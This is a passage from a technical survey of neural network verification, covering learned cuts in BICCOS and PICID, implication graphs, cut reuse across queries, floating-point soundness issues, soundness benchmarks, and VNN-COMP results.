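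Both multipliers are 0 in this branch, including the one for the phase the proof needs. A multiplier measures only the effect of the condition z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, but fixing a phase also replaces the neuron's triangle with an exact line, and here that alone closes the branch. If a verifier dropped every phase with a zero multiplier, the remaining phases would not be enough for the proof, so BICCOS also uses scores and always recomputes the bound.

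The procedure can repeat until the proof fails, but Zhou and colleagues ran only one round per closed branch, and only during the first 40 iterations of the search. BICCOS also merges pairs of cuts, such as δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 and δ₁ ≤ δ₂, which imply δ₁ = 0. BICCOS explores the tree level by level because branches near the top have fewer fixed phases, so their initial cuts are shorter.

Cuts found in one search tree can also tighten the bounds in another. If splitting neurons 1 and 3 first in one tree proves that they cannot both be inactive in a counterexample, the cut δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1 can immediately tighten the bounds in a tree that starts with neuron 5. Before the main search, BICCOS can therefore grow several shallow trees that share their cuts. In each of five rounds, it splits the 50 subproblems with the best bounds into 400 new ones. It then keeps the tree it has expanded most often, along with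 the cuts from all the trees.

### What the learned cuts achieved

Unlike GCP-CROWN, BICCOS needs no integer-programming solver, so it can also find cuts for the largest networks. The next table gives the percentage of queries verified with each source of cuts. The default setting adds the solver's cuts, the extra trees or both, depending on the size of the problem:

| Benchmark | Solver's cuts | Learned cuts | Learned cuts, several trees | Default setting |
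|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| oval22 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
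| cifar100 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| tinyimagenet | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Learned cuts did better than the solver's cuts on six benchmarks, including the two with the largest networks, and worse on three. The gap was widest on oval22, where the networks are small enough for the solver to find thousands of cuts. The default setting was best on seven benchmarks and tied for best on two, so the two kinds of cuts complement each other.

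Zhou and colleagues write that searching several trees significantly improves performance, and cite a rise to 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv, but that figure comes from the default setting. Adding the extra trees alone raised the percentage on two benchmarks, by one image each, and lowered it on four.

On CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, learned cuts reduced the average number of branches from 63,810 without any cuts to 18,614. But on CNN-A-Mix-4 the number rose from 1,566 to 26,609, perhaps because that average includes harder queries that the verifier could not solve before. On tinyimagenet the number barely changed, at 907 and 903. Shortening the cuts took a total of 3 to 20 seconds on hard queries, and growing several trees took 2 to 10 seconds, so these steps are not worthwhile for queries that would finish in a few seconds anyway.

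Zhou and colleagues also compared BICCOS cuts with Venus2's. They ran BICCOS first and passed its cuts to an ordinary integer-programming solver, so that GPU bound propagation could not give BICCOS an advantage in the final solve. The solver with BICCOS cuts was faster than Venus2 on all four benchmarks, even though Venus2 also split each problem into several programs.

### Finding the responsible phases in a certificate

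*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) identifies the responsible phases from the proof that closed the branch instead of guessing them. When a set of linear constraints has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of the constraints is a plain contradiction. The weights form a certificate, and any constraint with a weight of 0 was not needed for the contradiction.

Suppose a branch has fixed both neurons of the running example as active, along with ten unrelated neurons. Three of the constraints in that branch are:

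- x₁ + x₂ − 1.1 ≥ 0, because the first neuron is active
- −x₁ + x₂ − 1.1 ≥ 0, because the second is active
- 1 − x₂ ≥ 0, the upper limit on x₂

Adding the first two and twice the third gives the contradiction −0.2 ≥ 0. The ten other phases have a weight of 0, so the cut is δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1, with two variables instead of twelve. The sum does not use the claim about the output, so the cut is also an ordinary implication.

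Some constraints in the sum may be bounds that the verifier derived, such as a neuron's output being 0 because another neuron's phase made it inactive. Each derived bound has its own certificate. PICID first removes derived bounds that are not needed for the contradiction, then works back through the certificates of the rest until only original constraints and fixed phases remain. These phases form the cut. They are sufficient for a contradiction but need not be the shortest such list, since the same constraints can contradict each other in more than one way.

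The PICID verifier uses Marabou to reason about the network and CaDiCaL to reason about phases. CaDiCaL is a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. It stores each cut as a clause, meaning a condition that at least one of the listed phases must be different. The next table compares PICID with plain Marabou, both running on one thread and both writing proofs in the same format. The times are averages over proved queries that every tested version solved:

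| Benchmark | Proved: Marabou | Proved: PICID | Time: Marabou | Time: PICID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82 | 95 | 522 s | 226 s |
| SafeNLP | 202 | 246 | 94 s | 19 s |
| MNIST | 165 | 209 | 343 s | 75 s |

PICID also found more counterexamples on SafeNLP (620 against 578) but fewer on MNIST (25 against 36). Clause learning may not account for the whole speed-up, because the SAT solver also influences which neuron PICID splits on. Clause learning also does not make up for weaker bounds. NeuralSAT proved 135 of the ACAS Xu queries. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it also learns clauses from conflicts and runs on a GPU. Isac and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's speed to approximate bounding methods that PICID leaves out because they are hard to turn into detailed proofs.

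### Joining learned cuts to implications

BICCOS and PICID learn only from branches the search has already closed, whereas probing finds implications before the search has closed any. Davis and Wu combine both approaches in a single set of clauses. Probing supplies the first clauses, and each closed branch adds another, which PICID generates in Marabou and BICCOS generates in α,β-CROWN.

The logical check at each new subproblem, which can discard the subproblem or fix further phases, therefore covers learned cuts as well as implications.

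The verifier tries to shorten each new cut before adding it to the set. If only one phase remains in the cut, that neuron must be in the opposite phase for the entire query. The verifier then probes again once no branching decisions are in force, and the new implications can shorten later cuts. Probing inside every branch would tighten the bounds further, but each round takes about as long as the first, so probing would dominate the running time.

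### From three phases to two

Take two of the implications from the earlier four-neuron graph: if a is active, b is inactive, and if b is inactive, c is inactive. Suppose the search fixes c as inactive, then a fifth neuron e as active, then a as active, and closes the branch. The cut is

δₐ + δₑ − δ_c ≤ 1.

The implications already force c to be inactive whenever a is active. A counterexample with a and e both active would therefore have c inactive too, which is exactly the combination that the cut excludes. So the verifier can drop c:

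δₐ + δₑ ≤ 1.

Shortening the cut doubles the share of combinations it removes, from an eighth to a quarter. The shorter cut is stronger even if the verifier keeps the longer one and adds the implication from a to c as a separate cut, δₐ + δ_c ≤ 1. The point δₐ = δ_c = 0.5, δₑ = 1 satisfies both of those cuts but violates the shorter one.

Shortening a clause also makes the logical checks more effective. Suppose another branch fixes e as active. The shorter clause immediately forces a to be inactive. The longer clause only requires that a be inactive or c be active, and simple forward reasoning can't deduce more from it, even though c being active also requires a to be inactive.

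The full procedure has four steps:

1. Remove each phase that the others imply.
2. Follow the implications from all remaining phases. If they lead to both phases of some neuron, trace the two chains back to their starting points. At most two phases of the cut are responsible, and they replace it.
3. Ask the SAT solver whether the cut's phases contradict the whole set of clauses, including earlier cuts. If they do, keep only the phases that the solver used.
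4. Fix the phases one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most during probing, and run a quick bound computation after each. If the first j phases are already impossible together, they replace the cut.

The second and third steps can turn a long cut into a very short one, but they should rarely apply. The verifier made the same logical check when it entered the branch, so a contradiction can appear only if clauses have been added since.

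The fourth step can find combinations that checking neurons in pairs would miss, but the result depends on the order in which it adds the phases. If the order is p, q, r, it tests p, then p and q, then all three, so it never tests p and r without q. Davis and Wu call a cut minimal for the bounding method if this step leaves it unchanged, but the step shows only that no shorter initial part of that ordering is enough.

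### Results in two verifiers

Davis and Wu added the framework to versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN that already used PICID and BICCOS. The first three rows of this table are for Marabou, with a limit of 20 minutes per query, and the other four are for α,β-CROWN, with limits of 200 to 360 seconds. Each entry gives the result without and with the framework:

| Benchmark | Proved | Undecided | Mean time per proof | Mean subproblems |
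|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 40 → 15 | 142.2 → 75.6 s | 1,724 → 795 |
| MNIST | 102 → 137 | 122 → 85 | 12.8 → 37.7 s | 16 → 13 |
| SafeNLP | 242 → 266 | 238 → 235 | 42.5 → 25.9 s | 3,983 → 2,309 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 9 → 8 | 5.1 → 4.3 s | 2,447 → 1,583 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 18 → 16 | 13.3 → 10.1 s | 4,434 → 2,713 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 35 → 33 | 17.9 → 16.1 s | 9,096 → 2,652 |
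| TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 26 → 22 | 31.0 → 30.0 s | 1,684 → 1,763 |

The gain is clearest on ACAS Xu, where Marabou proved a quarter more queries and took about half as long per proof. On SafeNLP it proved 24 more queries but found only 575 counterexamples, down from 596, so it settled just three more queries in total. Davis and Wu explain that the framework changes the order in which Marabou explores subproblems, which can delay the one that contains a counterexample. This could not happen in α,β-CROWN, because an attack found every counterexample before the search began.

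They also counted how often the logical checks discarded a subproblem and how often the procedure managed to shorten a cut:

| Benchmark | Checks that discarded a subproblem | Cuts shortened | Queries with a shortening attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 1% | 96% | 27 of 147 |
| MNIST | 1% | 93% | 16 of 160 |
| SafeNLP | 1% | 96% | 61 of 365 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 6% | 22% | 20 of 27 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 4% | 29% | 43 of 55 |
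| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 2% | 16% | 74 of 84 |
| TinyImageNet | 7% | 47% | 84 of 117 |

The low success rate for the checks is expected because the verifier makes one at every subproblem, and a single success near the top of the tree can save many splits. Shortening had high success rates in Marabou, but these overstate its effect because most queries never produced a cut to shorten. On MNIST, Marabou proved 35 more queries but tried to shorten cuts on only 16, so at least 19 of the new proofs must have another cause. The most likely cause is the hull bounds from probing, which tightened about 1,000 bounds per query on MNIST. Davis and Wu did not switch the components off one at a time, so how much each contributed is uncertain.

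### Why the GPU verifier gained less

α,β-CROWN had fewer undecided queries to begin with, but that is only part of the explanation. The framework settled 63% of Marabou's undecided queries on ACAS Xu and 30% on MNIST, compared with 6% to 15% in α,β-CROWN. (SafeNLP, at 1%, is the exception.)

Avoiding a subproblem also saves α,β-CROWN less time than it saves Marabou. Bound propagation can process many subproblems in parallel on a GPU, as *Closing the Loop* notes, so removing some from a batch may barely reduce the time the batch takes. With the framework, Marabou needed 54% fewer subproblems and 47% less time on ACAS Xu, while α,β-CROWN needed 71% fewer subproblems but only 10% less time on CNN-B-Adv. Without it, Marabou spent about 80 milliseconds per subproblem on its benchmark, and α,β-CROWN spent about 2 milliseconds on its own.

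The existing methods in α,β-CROWN also left less room for improvement. BICCOS had already tried to shorten each cut by recomputing bounds, which may be why the new procedure succeeded much less often there than in Marabou. Probing tightened far fewer bounds per neuron in α,β-CROWN than it did in Marabou on ACAS Xu and MNIST. But the two verifiers ran on entirely different networks, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the hardware from that of the benchmarks.

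### Reusing cuts in later queries

Many applications involve a series of similar verification queries about one network. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, save the cuts from each query and load them into a SAT solver for later ones. They prove that a cut stays valid for a later query on the same network if that query's input set and set of forbidden outputs are each a subset of the corresponding set in the earlier query.

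The running example shows why the second condition matters. When the claim is that the output is at most 1, fixing either neuron as inactive closes the branch, so the verifier can learn δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 1. No input makes both neurons active, which completes the proof. If the verifier kept these cuts for the claim that the output is at most 0.8, it would wrongly accept that claim too, although the output reaches 0.9. The old cuts are invalid for the new claim because it forbids more outputs than the old one.

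An implication derived from the input set and the network alone needs to meet only the first condition. Davis and Wu describe the contents of their implication graph as facts about the network and its input set, and they propose reusing the graph across queries for this reason. But their set of clauses also contains learned cuts, and implications from later probes can depend on those cuts. A verifier would have to store the two kinds of fact separately or check both conditions.

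Reuse helps only if the earlier query ended with a counterexample or a timeout, because a proof would already cover every query that meets the two conditions. For example, reuse can help in a search for the largest radius at which a classifier is robust. After finding a counterexample at one radius, the verifier tries a smaller radius, whose input set lies inside the first.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested this in Marabou on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Reusing cuts raised the number of images for which Marabou determined the radius from 160 to 185 and lowered the mean time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. Their second test used input splitting on 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft. When a query timed out, the verifier halved the widest input range, and both halves inherited the query's cuts. Inheriting the cuts lowered the mean time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds and let the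 verifier settle the last two queries.

The third test searched for a small set of pixels enough to determine a classifier's decision about a traffic sign. The search produced reusable cuts for only 70 of 1,000 images. On those images, the average set shrank by only 0.5%, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, but the search reached small sets sooner.

In the radius test, Marabou saved about 107 cuts per image but used them to discard a subproblem or force a phase only about eight times. One reason may be that the cuts are long, since each includes every phase fixed in the closed branch. Cuts this long have no effect in the original tree, but they can have some in a later query, because the new search may split the neurons in a different order. Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening the cuts to future work.

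## Checking that a result is sound and a speed-up is real

The proofs behind implications and cuts assume that the verifier computes with real numbers and that its code is correct. In practice, verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to the nearest value the format can store, and their code can contain bugs. Rounding or a bug can make a verifier produce a false proof even if its method is valid.

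### Rounding and solver tolerances

Suppose the constants in the running example are −0.99999999 instead of −1.1. Both pre-activations are then 10⁻⁸ at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, so both neurons are active there. Single precision can't store this constant and rounds it to −1. A verifier using single precision therefore computes that z₁ + z₂ is at most 0 and wrongly concludes that the two neurons are never both active.

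The resulting cut does little harm here because it removes only inputs within about 10⁻⁸ of others that it keeps. It can hide a violation only if the claim fails by a similarly tiny amount or the network is extremely steep. A bug such as forgetting the extra terms in a cut that holds in only one branch can do much more damage, because the cut can then remove a large part of the input set.

Integer-programming solvers also allow small violations of their constraints. Suppose a solver treats δ = 0.00001 as 0, and a neuron's upper bound u is 1,000. The inequality y ≤ uδ then allows an output of 0.01 from a neuron that the solver treats as inactive. This error enlarges the set of permitted points, so it can create a false counterexample. The verifier can catch it by running the input through the real network. False proofs come from the solver computing a lower bound on f that is slightly too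 high, or reporting that a subproblem is infeasible when it isn't.

A verifier can protect its own bounds from rounding error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) lists only one of twelve tools, ERAN, as using sound arithmetic of this kind, and ERAN's guarantee did not cover the linear-programming solver. Rounding this way made ERAN up to 64 times slower than with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Venus used ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

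### An attack on a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit these errors systematically. Their target was MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which relies on Gurobi. The attack leaves the network unchanged and has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier only just proves it robust. A further change in brightness of less than 10⁻⁷ makes the proof fail.
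2. Shift the specification slightly so that the verifier returns the permitted input that comes closest to being misclassified.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that input, keeping those that bring it closer to misclassification, until the deployed network gets it wrong.

The final image lies within the permitted box, yet the verifier reported that no such image exists. Jia and Rinard constructed separate images for each of several CPU and GPU implementations of the same convolution, because each implementation rounds differently. When they changed one pixel by up to 10⁻⁶, the network's output fluctuated even though no ReLU changed phase, so the fluctuation came from rounding.

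Requiring f to exceed a small margin instead of 0 is safe only if the margin is larger than a proven limit on the combined rounding error of the verifier and the deployed network. Jia and Rinard warn that an ad hoc margin cannot restore the guarantee. They recommend modelling floating-point arithmetic in both the verifier and the network, or using quantised networks, which avoid the problem.

### Certifying an implication or a cut

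A verifier can certify an implication with a weighted sum of the kind that PICID uses. In the running example, adding the conditions z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 and 1 − x₂ ≥ 0 with weights 1, 1 and 2 gives the contradiction −0.2 ≥ 0. A separate program can check this sum with exact fractions, without relying on the solver that found the weights.

The weights don't have to be exact. Suppose the solver returns 0.999 instead of 1 for the second condition. The sum is then

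0.001x₁ − 0.001x₂ − 0.1989 ≥ 0.

The inputs no longer cancel, but each lies between −1 and 1, so the left side is at most −0.1969 and the contradiction still holds. An exact checker can use the output of a floating-point solver as long as the contradiction is larger than the error.

In deeper layers, the certificate must also include the certificates for the earlier bounds it relies on, as PICID's does. A cut learned from a closed branch can have a certificate too, but that certificate must include the claim being checked and any earlier cuts used to close the branch. Cuts that a verifier imports from a commercial solver are harder to certify, because the verifier must either prove each one itself or accept it from the solver without proof.

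A checked certificate removes the need to trust the verifier's arithmetic, but it applies to a network that computes with real numbers, so it doesn't rule out the differences between implementations that Jia and Rinard exploited. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs from every tool is a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Testing an implication

Even without certificates, a developer can catch many errors with three tests.

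The first check is to sample inputs and look for a violation, but random sampling can easily miss one. With constants of −0.9 in the running example, both neurons are active on 0.25% of the input square, so 1,000 random inputs have an 8% chance of missing that region. With constants of −0.99, the region is a hundred times smaller and the chance rises to about 98%. A gradient search that tries to increase the smaller of z₁ and z₂ leads straight to (0, 1) in both cases. The developer should also test any counterexamples found by an attack. Every real input must satisfy every implication, and a counterexample must also satisfy every learned cut.

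The second test is to solve the two-neuron problem exactly. To check that neurons i and j are never both active, maximise t subject to zᵢ ≥ t and zⱼ ≥ t. (For the other three types of implication, replace z with −z for each neuron that is inactive in the excluded pair.) This is a linear program in the first layer. In later layers it is an integer program, but it only has to include the part of the network that feeds into the two neurons. A negative maximum proves the implication, and a positive one comes with an input that violates it. In the running example, the maximum is −0.1, which is far larger in magnitude than any plausible rounding error. With constants of −0.9, the maximum is 0.1, so the implication fails. Checking a random selection of implications this way also shows how many hold only by a margin close to the solver's tolerance.

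The third test is to solve small problems with and without the cuts. If the cuts encode implications that hold for every input, the exact minimum of f should be the same, up to the solver's tolerance. Comparing the minimum is more sensitive than comparing yes-or-no answers, because a bad cut may change the minimum without changing the answer. Cuts learned from closed branches can legitimately change the minimum, so only the yes-or-no answers have to match for them.

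### Benchmarks with known answers

Developers also need hard queries with known answers. Comparing verifiers isn't enough, because a reported proof can be false even when no other tool finds a counterexample. This happened in 2023, when Marabou reported proofs for every query in a set of vision transformers. The organisers later traced these results to a problem in Marabou's use of an external solver.

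In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested whether verifiers are sound by planting 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. They trained each network to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin while classifying other nearby inputs correctly. The small margin helps to hide the counterexamples from gradient attacks, so a verifier can't settle the query early and has to run its full proof procedure. They trained against recent attacks as well as the newest one, which kept the network from becoming vulnerable to the earlier ones again. After training, they discarded any planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

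A planted counterexample could also help locate a faulty cut. The developer can compute the phases the counterexample produces and look for the first cut that excludes them.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logical formulas as ReLU networks. Its known answers come from the formulas, half of which are satisfiable. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 queries correctly.

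The competition still includes the vision transformer benchmark, where one tool again stood out in 2026. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, because its designers removed most queries with counterexamples. ACT's result therefore needs independent confirmation.

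### Measuring a speed-up

To measure how much implications help, an experiment should run the verifier with and without them while keeping everything else the same, including the initial bounds, the branching rule, the time limit and the hardware. The measured runtime has to include the time spent finding implications. Probing also tightens bounds, so a fair test of it would run the original verifier, then add only the tighter bounds, and then add the implications.

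Average solving times should be reported separately for proofs and counterexamples. In Davis and Wu's experiment on ACAS Xu, their framework roughly halved Marabou's average time per proof. But the average time to find a counterexample rose from 53.2 to 115.5 seconds, although Marabou found 24 counterexamples both with and without the framework. The average over all solved queries fell from about 125 to 82 seconds, which hides this slowdown.

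Averages over solved queries can also mislead when the two versions solve different queries. On MNIST, the framework proved 35 more queries, and the average time per proof roughly tripled. If it also proved the original 102 queries, each in the same time as before, the 35 new proofs would have taken about 110 seconds each and would account for the entire increase.

Including the unsolved queries reverses the result. If each timeout counts as the full 1,200 seconds, the average over all 251 MNIST queries falls from 607 to 448 seconds. But timeouts account for more than 90% of the total time in both versions, so a different limit would change the result. It is better to report the number of timeouts, the average time on queries that both versions solved, and how many queries each version solved that the other did not.

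The number of subproblems helps explain a change in running time. If the number falls but the time doesn't, the added work per subproblem is probably offsetting the gain. The number depends less on hardware than time does, but it can't replace time as a measure, because one subproblem with many cuts may take longer than several without them.

Startup time matters on easy queries. In 2026, the competition measured startup times from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Once started, α,β-CROWN solved many of the ACAS Xu queries in about two seconds. The organisers adjust each tool's time limit to account for differences in startup time.

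### Venus and its successors in competition

The VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on shared benchmarks, using cloud machines of equal cost. Venus entered in 2021 with both dependency cuts and dependency-based branching, in the version known as Venus2. It came seventh of twelve tools with 189.2 points, against 779.7 for α,β-CROWN. Much of the gap came from entering only three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Venus2 | α,β-CROWN |
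|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 93.1 | 90.7 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.6 | 100 |
| NN4Sys (database indexes) | 28.5 | 100 |

Each score is a percentage of the best tool's points. Venus2 did slightly better than the winner on ACAS Xu, where it solved 184 of 186 queries and the rules gave a bonus for speed. Venus2 also lost 100 points, before scaling, for one answer that disagreed with the other tools. Bak and colleagues note that such an answer could still be correct, because the competition did not yet require counterexamples.

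The current rules give 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for a timeout and −150 for an incorrect answer, with no bonus for speed. The next table shows the main standings for 2025 and 2026. The last column lists the cuts or learned clauses mentioned in each tool's competition entry:

| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Cuts or learned clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | GCP-CROWN and BICCOS |
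| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | None mentioned |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | None mentioned |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | Clauses learned from conflicts |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | None mentioned |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | None mentioned |

None of these entries mentions searching, as Venus did, for implications between pairs of neurons. Elena Botoeva, who led the 2020 Venus paper, co-developed Bright, which came seventh in 2026. Bright's entry describes GPU bound propagation and optionally passing subproblems to an integer-programming solver, but no dependency analysis.

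The standings can't show how much the cuts contribute, because the tools differ in many other ways. Vibecheck came within 3% of α,β-CROWN, though its description doesn't mention cuts. Its developers had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months, and it gave no incorrect results in 2026. On the hardest robustly trained image classifiers, α,β-CROWN proved 27 queries and Vibecheck proved 22, but both proved 139 on TinyImageNet.

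Rankings also depend on what counts as a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a specification on one machine but not on another, so they scored the 2025 results with and without a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Adding the tolerance made NNV and nnenum swap places in the ranking and raised the number of incorrect results for the sampling-based tool SobolBox from 55 to 437.

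A tolerance can make a proof and a counterexample both seem correct, because the counterexample may violate only the relaxed specification. In 2026, the organisers therefore required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input set. If its output met the violation condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that produced it avoided a penalty, but the counterexample could not invalidate another tool's proof.

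Penalties still affected the ranking. NeuralSAT lost all its points on SafeNLP because of 86 incorrect results, a count that includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. If each of those answers had scored zero instead of −150, NeuralSAT would have finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

### Network sizes and other activations

The 2026 benchmarks range from networks with a few hundred parameters to one with 138 million, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. These are the results for α,β-CROWN:

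| Benchmark | Parameters | Nonlinear parts | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | ReLU, max pooling | 18 of 18 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ReLU | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000–680,000 | ReLU, sigmoid, trigonometric | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Includes softmax | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Sign, max pooling | 36 of 45 |

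Some VGGNet16 queries allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the network's neurons stable. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their designers left out queries that simple bound propagation could easily prove. On the traffic-sign networks, the tools solved 36 of the 45 queries, all by finding a counterexample.

Implications carry over to other activations that consist of a few linear pieces. For example, a leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to 0, so it still has two phases, and fixing one makes the neuron linear. A sigmoid has no linear pieces, so the verifier still has to approximate it after fixing the sign of its input. The verifier can split the input's range further and record implications such as "if zᵢ is at least 0.5, zⱼ is at most −1", but no finite number of splits makes the function exactly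 linear.

In networks that combine ReLUs with other activation functions, implications between the ReLUs remain valid as long as the bounds on the other functions are sound. Davis and Wu's implication graph contains only ReLU phases, so it could help with the ReLU part of such a network but would not reduce the error from approximating a sigmoid or softmax.
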